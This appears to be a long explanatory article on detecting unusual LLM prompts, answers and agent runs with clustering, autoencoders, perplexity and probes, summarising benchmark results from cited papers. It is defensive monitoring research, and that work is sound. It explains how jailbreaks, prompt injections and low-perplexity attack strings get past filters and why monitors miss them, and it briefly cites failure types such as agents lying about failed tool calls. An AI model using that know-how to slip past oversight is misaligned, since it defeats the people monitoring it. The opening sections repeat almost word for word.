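# Detecting unusual LLM prompts and outputs with clustering and autoencoders: methods and false alarms

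## What these detectors do and how they are judged

Anomaly detection is the search for items that depart from an ordinary pattern. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and network operators use it to find intruders. Researchers now apply it to the prompts and outputs of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A detector learns from examples of ordinary traffic, then gives each new item an anomaly score, which is higher the less the item resembles those examples. It flags the item if the score passes a threshold. In its pure form, the detector is built without any examples of attacks.

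Suppose an internet provider runs a support chatbot, and nearly everything customers type is a short English question about bills or routers. One afternoon, the chatbot receives three unusual messages: a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse; its first question in Welsh, about an engineer who is late; and a customer's spreadsheet of call charges, pasted in as several hundred lines of figures. All three will probably get high anomaly scores because they look nothing like the usual traffic, but only the jailbreak is a threat.

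*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that some authors use separate words for these cases. An anomaly comes from a different process than the normal data (the jailbreak), an outlier is a rare draw from the normal data (the spreadsheet), and a novelty belongs to a region that the normal data have only begun to occupy (the Welsh question, if more Welsh speakers follow). The review then drops the distinction because essentially the same methods find all three. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop attacks, because the score alone does not separate an attacker from a Welsh speaker.

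### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The method relies on two assumptions, stated by Goldstein and Uchida (2016) in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*: anomalies differ from the norm in their features, and they are rare. Ruff and colleagues formalise this by defining normal behaviour as a probability distribution with density p⁺(x) and anomalies as the points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small cut-off τ, so an anomaly need not be harmful. Their "concentration assumption" is that most normal data fit inside a small, bounded region, while anomalies may lie anywhere.

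*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial prompts to LLMs must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, and so are unusual by definition. Unusualness would be a good proxy for harm if that were true and harmless text stayed within the usual range, but neither condition is safe to assume.

Harmless but unusual inputs are the more visible problem. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a case similar to the Welsh one. They machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili and passed them to a safety classifier combined with an anomaly detector, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The combination flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, while the safety classifier alone flagged none. Alarming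 words can also cause false alarms on harmless English prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of someone asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake.

Attacks that read like ordinary requests are harder to detect. One common anomaly score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. It works well on gibberish. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) includes results for perplexity on jailbreaks that people wrote by hand in fluent prose. A jailbreak of a type called AIM scored higher than a harmless prompt only about 52% of the time. For one "developer mode" prompt the figure was 43%, which is worse than chance. For another hand-written type, which dictates how the answer must begin, it was 97%.

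Ganguly and colleagues found the same limit in their own, more elaborate detector. When they treated the preferred answers in a public dataset as safe and the rejected answers as harmful, neither their detector nor any other they tried did significantly better than chance. The two sets were nearly identical in wording, and the "safe" one contained plenty of profanity. Their detector did very well against a jailbreak that disguises harmful demands as a student's questions. But the harmless items in their benchmarks come from their own safe corpus, so that result is little evidence of whether the detector would accept a real chemistry student's questions.

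## What these detectors do and how they are judged

Anomaly detection looks for items that differ from an ordinary pattern. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments and network operators to find intruders. Researchers now apply it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, by monitoring their prompts and outputs. A detector learns from examples of ordinary traffic and, in its pure form, is built without any examples of attacks. It gives each new item an anomaly score, which rises the less the item resembles the ordinary examples, and flags the item if the score passes a threshold.

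Suppose an internet provider runs a support chatbot, and nearly everything customers type is a short English question about bills or routers. One afternoon, the chatbot receives three different kinds of message. The first is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The second is the chatbot's first question in Welsh, about an engineer who is late. The third is several hundred lines of call charges that a customer pasted from a spreadsheet. A detector will probably give all three high scores because they look nothing like the usual messages, although only the jailbreak is a threat.

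*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that some authors use separate words for these cases. An anomaly comes from a different process than the normal data (the jailbreak), an outlier is a rare draw from the normal data (the spreadsheet), and a novelty belongs to a region that the normal data have only begun to occupy (the Welsh question, if more Welsh speakers follow). Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop attacks, because the score alone does not separate an attacker from a Welsh speaker.

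### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The method assumes that anomalies are rare and differ from the norm in their features (Goldstein and Uchida, 2016, *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*). Ruff and colleagues define this formally. Normal behaviour follows a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and anomalies are the points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small cut-off τ. This definition does not consider whether a point is harmful. They also make a "concentration assumption" that most normal data fit inside a small, bounded region, while anomalies may lie anywhere.

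*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to exploit an LLM's weaknesses, and so are unusual by definition. Unusualness would be a good proxy for harm if that were true and harmless text were never unusual, but neither is a safe assumption.

The more visible problem is false alarms on harmless but unusual text. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili and passed them to a safety classifier combined with an anomaly detector, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The combination flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, while the safety classifier alone flagged none. Harmless English prompts can also set off detectors if they contain alarming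 words. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of someone asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake.

Attacks that read like ordinary requests are harder to notice. One common anomaly score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports perplexity results for jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. A prompt of the AIM type scored higher than a harmless prompt only about 52% of the time, and one "developer mode" prompt did so 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. A prompt from the prefix-injection family, which dictates how the answer must begin, scored higher 97% of the time.

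Ganguly and colleagues met the same limit with their own, more elaborate detector. They treated the preferred answers in a public dataset as safe and the rejected answers as harmful, and no method they tried did significantly better than chance. The paired answers were nearly identical, and the "safe" ones contained plenty of profanity. Their detector did very well against a jailbreak that disguises harmful demands as a student's questions. But the harmless items in their benchmarks come from their own safe corpus, so the result is weak evidence about whether the detector would let a real chemistry student's questions through.

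The assumption that anomalies are rare can also fail. Goldstein and Uchida point out that in network intrusion, suspicious accesses sometimes outnumber normal ones, and a detector fitted directly to the raw data will fail. Someone who sends the support chatbot the same jailbreak ten thousand times could likewise produce a dense cluster that looks ordinary.

### Why anyone wants this approach

The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It needs examples of what it is supposed to catch, but new attacks keep appearing. Zhang and colleagues describe one family of attacks that uses kinds of input the model met in its original training but that its safety training hardly covered, such as a harmful request encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. To account for new classes of attack, *Machine Learning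 for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removes one whole type of jailbreak from the training data and measures detection on that type.

Feng and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained guard models on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations, one guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but, on average, only 38.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds left out of its training data. Adding an anomaly detector raised the second figure to 44.8%, which closed a small part of the gap.

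Detectors trained on labeled examples perform better when the labels cover the attacks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) compared detectors fitted only to safe data with a simple classifier that had seen unsafe examples, and the classifier performed better on all six language models tested. The paper explicitly does not recommend its method as a standalone replacement for supervised safety systems.

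### From traffic to flag

A detector first learns what is ordinary from a set of examples called reference data. Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions, and Chen and colleagues pooled roughly 206,000 examples for each language model. A company would more likely use its own logs.

The next step is to turn each item into a list of numbers. One option is an embedding, which a separate network produces so that similar texts get similar lists. Two questions about a broken router, for example, get similar lists even if they share few words. Another option is to use activations, the numbers that the language model computes at a given layer while it processes the text. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model often lack, while an embedding requires only the text. Chen and colleagues record the activations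 at the last token (word fragment) of the model's answer, which gives about 4,096 numbers for some of their models.

The next step is to model ordinary items. The model may be a set of clusters, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress ordinary items and rebuild them), or a single cloud of points with a centre and a spread, which Feng and colleagues used. The choice of model determines the anomaly score. With clusters, the score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre. With an autoencoder, it is the error in the rebuilt item. With a single cloud, it is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre adjusted for how widely the data vary in each direction.

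To turn scores into flags, the builder scores a set of harmless examples, the calibration data, and picks a threshold. Feng and colleagues set theirs at the value t for which P(S(x) > t) = α, where S(x) is the score of a familiar harmless conversation and α is the share of those conversations the builder is willing to flag. With their 2,160 conversations and α = 0.01, about 22 score above the threshold. A team that only wants to review the strangest items can skip the threshold and rank all items by score.

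The action taken after a flag matters as much as the score. The system can block the answer or send the conversation to a reviewer. Ganguly and colleagues score the answer while the model is still writing it, as often as every 20 tokens, so that the system can cut it off midway. Checking outputs matters partly because of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email it has to summarise, to make the model follow them instead of its user's. Operators can tolerate more false alarms when each one takes a reviewer ten seconds than when each one cuts off a customer. Chen and colleagues warn that operators who tire of false alarms may loosen the threshold and lose real detections too.

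### Three settings under one name

Papers call their detectors "unsupervised" in situations that differ a good deal, and the difference decides what data a builder needs.

In the loosest setting, the detector is trained on unlabelled traffic that may already contain attacks. Ruff and colleagues write this as a mixture, P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the normal data, P⁻ the anomalies and η the contamination rate. *VLMGuard* (2024) uses the same form for user prompts collected from a deployed model that reads both images and text, treating malicious prompts as rare contamination. The more attacks the data contain, the more they distort the detector's boundary around normal data. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) lists reconstruction methods, which include autoencoders, as needing clean training data, and older methods such as nearest neighbours as not needing it.

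One-class training fits the detector on examples the builder believes are normal. Chen and colleagues do this and call it unsupervised. Goldstein and Uchida call it semi-supervised and object to an earlier study that claimed to evaluate unsupervised techniques but used a training phase. Ruff and colleagues find that use of "semi-supervised" confusing. They add that builders can rarely be certain their data is clean, so in practice one-class training often becomes fitting on contaminated traffic.

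Other methods add a few labels. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) combines mostly normal unlabelled data with a handful of labelled normal and anomalous items. *RoSAS* (2023) describes methods that use dozens of known anomalies as drastically better at detection than methods that use none. A company that has already caught thirty jailbreaks therefore has good reason to use them as labelled anomalies.

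A detector fitted only on benign data can still depend on labelled harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues fit their outlier detector on benign prompts and use no jailbreaks, but they use known harmful requests as anchors. Feng and colleagues fit their Mahalanobis detector on safe conversations, but the activations come from a guard model trained on unsafe ones, and they used familiar unsafe conversations to decide how much weight to give the detector. These choices are legitimate, but a builder without labelled attacks cannot expect the same results.

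### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 1,000 harmless messages and 10 attacks, and suppose a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 952 | 1,010 |

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 harmless messages and 10 attacks, and flags 50 of the harmless messages and 8 of the attacks. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages it flags, 5%. Its detection rate, which papers also call recall or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks it flags, 80%. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, 8 out of 58 or about 14%, so a reviewer checking the flags sees about six harmless messages for every attack.

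Precision depends heavily on the mix of unusual and ordinary prompts. The test set in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) has 1,050 unusual prompts and 954 ordinary ones. On such a mix, the same detector, still flagging 80% of unusual prompts and 5% of ordinary ones, would have a precision of about 95%. The FPR does not depend on the proportion of attacks, but it does depend on which harmless items are used to measure it, as the Swahili conversations showed.

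AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 52% and 43% for perplexity above were AUROCs. In the example, 10 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages make 10,000 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the attack scores higher. The table covers only one threshold, so its counts are consistent with any AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99, depending on how the scores fall on either side of that threshold.

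Since a deployed detector runs at one threshold, papers often also report performance at a single threshold. Some fix the FPR and report the detection rate. Others, including one by Ganguly and colleagues, fix the detection rate at 95% and report the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged, usually written FPR@95. A result with a higher AUROC can be worse on these measures. For example, one detector that Chen and colleagues built had a higher AUROC on Llama 3 8B (0.937) than on Ministral 8B (0.914), but at a 5% FPR it caught 46% of the unsafe items on Llama and 68% on Ministral.

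## Choosing what to measure in a prompt, an answer or an agent's run

A detector can only pick up differences that appear in the numbers it receives. If the support chatbot's detector receives only the length of each message, the pasted call charges stand out, the Welsh question does not, and a jailbreak stands out only if it happens to be long. The options below are ordered roughly from least to most computation.

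### Characters and words

The simplest features are the text's length and its share of digits, punctuation, capitals or non-Latin letters. They take almost no compute, and a reviewer can see at once why a message scored high. They work well for detecting pasted tables, Base64 strings and long runs of symbols. They don't measure meaning, so a request to reset a router and a request to hack one get nearly the same values.

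TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) adds vocabulary. Each word t in a text d gets the weight

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t)),

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the reference data, and df(t) is the number of those texts that contain the word. Suppose the reference data are 10,000 support questions. If 5,000 of them contain "router", one use of that word has a weight of log 2, or about 0.7. If only one contains "detonator", one use has a weight of log 10,000, or about 9.2.

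A word that never occurs in the reference data has no defined TF-IDF weight, because its document frequency, df(t), is zero. Common software skips such words, which discards the clearest evidence that a text is new, so a builder should count them separately. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes TF-IDF as efficient and easy to interpret but unable to capture relations in meaning. TF-IDF treats "broadband" as no closer to "internet" than to "banana".

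### Perplexity

Perplexity requires a language model that reports how probable it finds each token. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the usual definition for a text of N tokens:

log PPL = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A company that runs its own model can get this number with almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out.

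Perplexity did well early on against attacks in which a program searches for a string of gibberish that makes the model comply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught every gibberish prompt, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. When the program also searched for low perplexity, its prompts could almost always get past the filter. They got past less reliably when the filter measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens, because a short burst of gibberish was no longer averaged with a long readable passage.

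Perplexity is low when words are predictable, so a perplexity filter can miss fluent jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran such a filter over 3,000 records of these attacks at five thresholds, and it flagged none, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. Perplexity filters can also flag harmless text that is unpredictable. The Gemini paper lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely false alarms, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, jargon and multilingual text.

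### Sentence embeddings

Computing an embedding takes one pass through a separate network, and the result captures what a text is about far better than word counts do. Three benchmarks have tested this approach to anomaly detection by running standard detectors on embeddings of texts.

The largest is *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026), which combined 33 embeddings with 10 detectors on 12 versions of public datasets. Xiao and Fan fitted each detector to one kind of text and tested whether it flagged another. In one dataset, psychology abstracts are normal and abstracts from other sciences are anomalies. In another, positive film reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies.

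The choice of embedding strongly affected detection performance. The simple k-nearest neighbours (kNN) detector scores a text by its distance to the k-th closest training example. Its average AUROC was 0.676 with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, and 0.907 with the best embedding for each dataset. An autoencoder reached 0.895 under the same conditions as the latter, so the more complex method brought no advantage.

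These figures overstate both detectors' performance, because picking the best embedding for each dataset requires labelled anomalies. Averaged over all embeddings, kNN scored 0.777 and the autoencoder 0.789. The choice of detector also made some difference. Isolation forest, which measures how few random splits separate a point from the rest, reached only 0.805 with its best embeddings.

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 methods on eight datasets and found that the choice of embedding made a large difference. On a set of news stories where world news was the anomaly, the score of one neural version of nearest neighbours rose from 0.769 with embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model, to 0.923 with newer ones from OpenAI. But on spam text messages, the same detector with the OpenAI embeddings scored 0.719, while a method that learns from the raw words scored 0.940. The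 spam was full of phone numbers, capitals and odd formatting, which is a reason to keep some surface features alongside an embedding.

Cao and colleagues tested eight embeddings with eight detectors on six datasets. They fitted the detectors on data that included the anomalies, which made up about 3% of the texts. The best combination scored 0.964 on spam emails, but scores on hate speech and offensive language rarely exceeded 0.6. A spam email advertising painkillers in scrambled spelling lay at the edge of the embedding space, whereas a short tweet calling the MeToo movement racist lay in the middle of the ordinary tweets. Cao and colleagues conclude that spam forms its own compact groups, while offensive posts are scattered among normal ones.

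A detector can miss anomalies that form a compact group. On spam text messages, kNN with one OpenAI embedding had an AUROC of 0.229, so a spam message usually looked more ordinary than a legitimate one, probably because each spam message had other spam messages close by in the data. As with the repeated jailbreak, the remedy is to remove known attacks from the reference data.

Nearly all the anomalies in these benchmarks are held-out topics, sentiments or senders, or spam, and none are attacks on a language model. High scores on them show that embeddings separate subjects well, but they are weak evidence that a detector would catch a jailbreak on the same subject as ordinary traffic. The film reviews are a closer parallel because both classes discuss the same things and differ in attitude. On those reviews, the average AUROC of Xiao and Fan's detectors stayed between 0.44 and 0.56 for every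 embedding.

Xiao and Fan also gave a language model 100 normal texts and asked it to rate new ones. On film reviews, this method scored 0.731 with Mistral 7B, against 0.547 for kNN on embeddings from a related model. Over all 12 datasets, however, its average score was 0.559, against 0.792 for kNN. Asking a model can therefore help detect unusual attitude or intent, but it is a poor replacement for embedding distances when the anomaly is a change of subject.

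### Activations and sparse features

For a company that hosts its own model, the main expense of using activations is extracting and storing them. Activations reflect how that model processed the text, which can matter if, for instance, the model decodes a Base64 request that a separate embedding network cannot decode.

The builder has to choose a layer. Chen and colleagues used layers 20 to 30, depending on the model, in the middle to late part of the network. They reasoned that features relevant to safety have formed by then, while the last layers become more specialised for predicting the next word.

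Testing layers on data like the classifier's training data may not show which layer to use. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained classifiers on activations to recognise injected text, and most layers scored close to 1.0 on held-out training data. They therefore chose the layer closest to the middle from those nearly tied for best. In applications absent from the training data, this was the best layer for three of their six models, but on Qwen3.5-9B its AUROC was 0.08 lower than the best layer's.

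The builder also has to choose between the last token and an average over all tokens. In an ordinary LLM, only the last token's activations can draw on the entire text. Xiao and Fan found that the last token usually worked better for their embeddings. On spam text messages with one version of LLaMA-3, it scored 0.909, against 0.724 for the average. With another version, on encyclopedia entries, the average scored higher, at 0.948 against 0.754, so a builder has reason to try both.

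A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Chen and colleagues train theirs to reproduce the activations, with a penalty on the total strength of the active features. In some of their models, 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a given input. In their tests, SAE features raised the mean AUROC of one clustering detector from 0.692 to 0.806. This method needs an SAE for that exact model and layer, and the builder must replace it when the model changes.

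### Features of an agent's run

An agent is an LLM that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as an email account or a database. Simple measurements of each run include the number of steps, the tools used, the tokens consumed and the delay between steps. These can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop or using a tool for the first time. *TraceAegis* (2025) records the order of the tool calls and each tool's input and output at the gateway the calls pass through, so it needs no access to the agent's prompts or internal states.

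Simple measurements miss attacks that change only the content. An injected instruction that makes a payment agent send money to a different account may leave the run's tools, steps and length unchanged. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared classifiers trained on labelled attacks. One that used tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments scored 0.640. With embeddings of the arguments and responses instead, the same type of classifier scored 0.917, and a simpler one based on decision trees scored 0.975.

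Content features still missed many attacks that changed only the input of tools. In one test, the first content classifier caught 37% of these, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both the input and the output. Replacing one file path with another, for example, barely changes an embedding. The high scores may also partly reflect writing style, because all the attacked runs came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight.

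Zavrak also found that the classifier without content features scored a misleading 0.898, instead of 0.640, when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. It had largely learned which tools belonged to which task. This dependence on familiar tools can cause false alarms. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitor for systems of several agents, had an FPR of 89% after a tool changed.

### Prompt, answer, pair or whole run

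A detector that scores the prompt can stop an attack before the model writes anything, but it cannot determine whether the model would have refused. Scoring the answer addresses this, but the model draws each answer y at random from a distribution p(y | x) that depends on the prompt x. A correct answer can therefore be rare because its prompt is rare, as when a customer writes in Welsh and the model replies in Welsh.

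A detector can score an answer y by how rare it is in the traffic as a whole, −log p(y), or by how unlikely it is given its prompt x, −log p(y | x). The second score is closer to what a builder wants, but the chatbot's own probabilities are a poor way to compute it. A jailbreak works by making the chatbot likely to give the harmful answer, so that answer would get a low score. The detector has to learn from ordinary traffic which answers normally follow which prompts.

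Because of random sampling, the same question may get a two-line answer one day and a ten-line answer the next, with different anomaly scores. A builder can measure this variation by generating and scoring several answers to each of a few hundred ordinary questions. If scores vary as much among answers to one question as they do between questions, a flag on a single answer means little.

Scoring a prompt and answer together, or a task and an agent's run, can help. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first averaged the embeddings of an agent's steps and gave the result to standard unsupervised detectors. Their F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, stayed below 0.70. Training an embedding network to match each task with its valid runs raised F1 to about 0.82, though this version handled changes in run format badly and ignored the order of steps. For a chatbot, activations at the end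 of the answer are a simple way to represent the pair, because the model computes them from both the prompt and the answer.

The poor first result illustrates a general problem with scoring a whole run. If one step out of 20 is abnormal, it shifts the average by only a twentieth of its own deviation. Using the highest step score avoids this but gives harmless runs more chances to trigger an alarm. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 20 steps has an 18% chance. To detect prompt injection, it is natural to score each email, web page or file as the agent reads it.

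### Preparing the numbers

Cleaning the text can remove evidence. Li and colleagues deleted web addresses, HTML tags and unnecessary special characters from their datasets. Cao and colleagues kept everything, reasoning that any symbol might indicate an anomaly. Keeping everything is safer when looking for attacks. Truncating long texts can also remove evidence. Zavrak's embeddings covered only the first 512 characters of each input, so an instruction hidden further down would not affect the score. Splitting a long text into pieces and scoring each one avoids this but takes more computation.

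Length normalisation stops a score from rising just because a text is long. Perplexity does this by dividing by the number of tokens, and builders usually scale TF-IDF vectors to the same magnitude. Length still affects the scores, because an average over five tokens varies roughly ten times as much as an average over 500, so very short messages get extreme scores by chance. Comparing each message with reference texts of similar length reduces this problem.

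Features also need comparable scales. If a detector measures distance using tokens (in the thousands) and delay (in seconds), the token count will determine almost all of the distance. Standardising divides each feature by its standard deviation. Whitening also removes correlations between features, by computing z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ is the mean of the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix. The length of z is the Mahalanobis distance of x from the mean. For 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate. With too little reference data, whitening magnifies differences along directions that hardly vary, so noise produces large distances.

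Even well-scaled distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose a harmless item has d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the centre averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). An attack that shifts one feature by five standard deviations adds 25 to the squared distance, on average. With 20 features, harmless items score about 20 ± 6, so the attack stands out. With 4,096 features, they score about 4,096 ± 91, and the extra 25 is well within the ordinary variation.

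Real features are far from independent, which makes the problem with distances in high dimensions less severe. Chen and colleagues grouped safe examples into clusters and kept the features most often active in each. The median number of directions that accounted for 90% of the variance was 22 for Llama 3 8B and 20 for Qwen3-8B, out of 16,384 SAE features. Nearest-neighbour methods were among the more robust in tests by Cao and colleagues, who nonetheless repeat the standard warning about distances in high dimensions.

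Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions by keeping the directions in which the reference data vary most. It may therefore discard the directions in which an attack differs from those data. Li and colleagues used PCA to cut OpenAI embeddings from 3,072 numbers to 768. On the news stories, the score of a detector that compares local densities fell from 0.896 to 0.798, while that of the neural nearest-neighbour detector fell only from 0.907 to 0.890. On film reviews, the neural nearest-neighbour detector improved from 0.664 to 0.681. Both detectors took longer per text after the reduction. PCA can also be used as a detector itself, by scoring each item on how much of it the kept directions fail to reproduce. This is one of the ten detectors in Text-ADBench.

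UMAP is a non-linear alternative designed to keep neighbouring points together. It is useful for plots and sometimes before clustering, but it does not preserve distances faithfully. It also places a new item according to its nearest reference examples, so an attack far from all of them can land inside an ordinary cluster. A distance threshold on UMAP coordinates is therefore risky.

### When length and position do the work

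Features can also make a detector look much better than it is. Kale and Vishwanath studied prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models. In the usual test, a classifier has to separate the moments just after an agent reads injected text from the other moments in attacked runs. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, do this almost perfectly.

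A classifier can also score well without using any information from the model or the words in the text. Kale and Vishwanath trained one on four numbers describing the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three giving the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. It scored between 0.91 and 0.98 AUROC. With the position numbers alone, it scored 0.80 to 0.86 in applications seen during training. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, so a high score on this test does not show that a probe has detected the injection itself.

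A fairer test compared each attack with harmless cases at the same moment of the same task. A "clean twin" is that moment with the injection removed. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting, including its claim to be an important message from the user, but has harmless content, such as a notice that a meeting has moved. Against clean twins, the seven-number classifier's performance fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes still ranked most attacks above their twins, but at the default threshold they flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

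These probes are trained on labelled injections. A one-class detector has no labels to learn such a shortcut from, but the warning still applies. If the attacks in a test are longer or come later than the harmless items, any score that rises with length or position will have a high AUROC. One-class training also doesn't teach the detector to ignore these properties, so a harmless message that is unusually long or late will look anomalous too. A simple check is to fit the detector to length and position alone. If its AUROC barely falls, the original result is weak evidence that it detects attacks.

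Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples. They also added the remaining moments of clean runs, and attacks in plain text without the formatting. The table gives the median share of harmless cases flagged at the default threshold. "Harmless instructions" are sentences meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. None of the probes' training data included them.

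| Harmless case | Familiar applications, standard probe | Familiar applications, matched examples | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

Some of the improvement came from a different training recipe, which reduced alarms on twins in familiar applications from 80% to 59% on the standard data. The matched examples accounted for most of the rest, and both kinds were necessary. With the recipe and layer held fixed, adding only twins cut alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes cut alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding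 twins. The improvement carried over only partly to other attack formats. In familiar applications, the improved probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two such formats.

In new applications, however, the improved probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The benefit also depends on the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs, the standard probe caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the improved probe caught 74%. They argue that most clean twins already score below such a strict threshold, so the shortcut does little harm there.

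A one-class detector can also use matched examples. Harmless look-alikes can go into its reference data, so that formatting alone no longer seems unusual, and clean twins can go into its test set. Fitting the detector still requires no labelled attacks, but whoever writes convincing look-alikes has to know what attacks look like.

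## Flagging by clustering: k-means and DBSCAN

Ordinary traffic usually contains several distinct groups. The support chatbot's customers ask about bills, slow connections and moving house, and the embeddings of these questions lie in different places. A single centre could fall in a gap between the groups, and an attack that landed there would look typical. Clustering algorithms find the groups, and a detector can then flag whatever fits none of them.

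### K-means

K-means divides the data into k clusters, where the builder chooses k. Each cluster Cᵢ has a centre μᵢ, the average of its members. The algorithm tries to minimise the within-cluster sum of squares, which Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data*, write as

WCSS = Σᵢ Σ_{x ∈ Cᵢ} ‖x − μᵢ‖².

This is the sum of the squared distances from each item to the centre of its cluster. Huang and colleagues apply it to readings from a drilling rig, but the formula is the same for embeddings.

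K-means starts from k random centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Suppose the data are six messages of 4, 6, 8, 40, 44 and 48 words, k is 2, and the starting centres are 4 and 6. The 4-word message is assigned to the centre at 4, and the other five to the centre at 6, which moves to their average, 29.2. The messages of 6 and 8 words are now closer to 4 than to 29.2, so they switch clusters, and the centres move to 6 and 44. Nothing changes after that, and the sum of squared distances to the centres is 40.

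A bad starting point can leave k-means with a poor grouping, so practitioners run it many times and keep the result with the lowest sum of squares. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used spherical k-means with 30 random starts for every k from 2 to 10. This variant is for embeddings of length 1 and compares their directions instead of their positions. For two such embeddings, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so straight-line distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order.

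There are two common ways to turn the clusters into flags. The distance rule gives each item the score

s(x) = minᵢ ‖x − μᵢ‖,

its distance to the nearest centre. In the example, a new message of 20 words is 14 from the centre at 6 and 24 from the centre at 44, so it scores 14. The small-cluster rule flags every member of a cluster that contains less than, say, 1% of the data.

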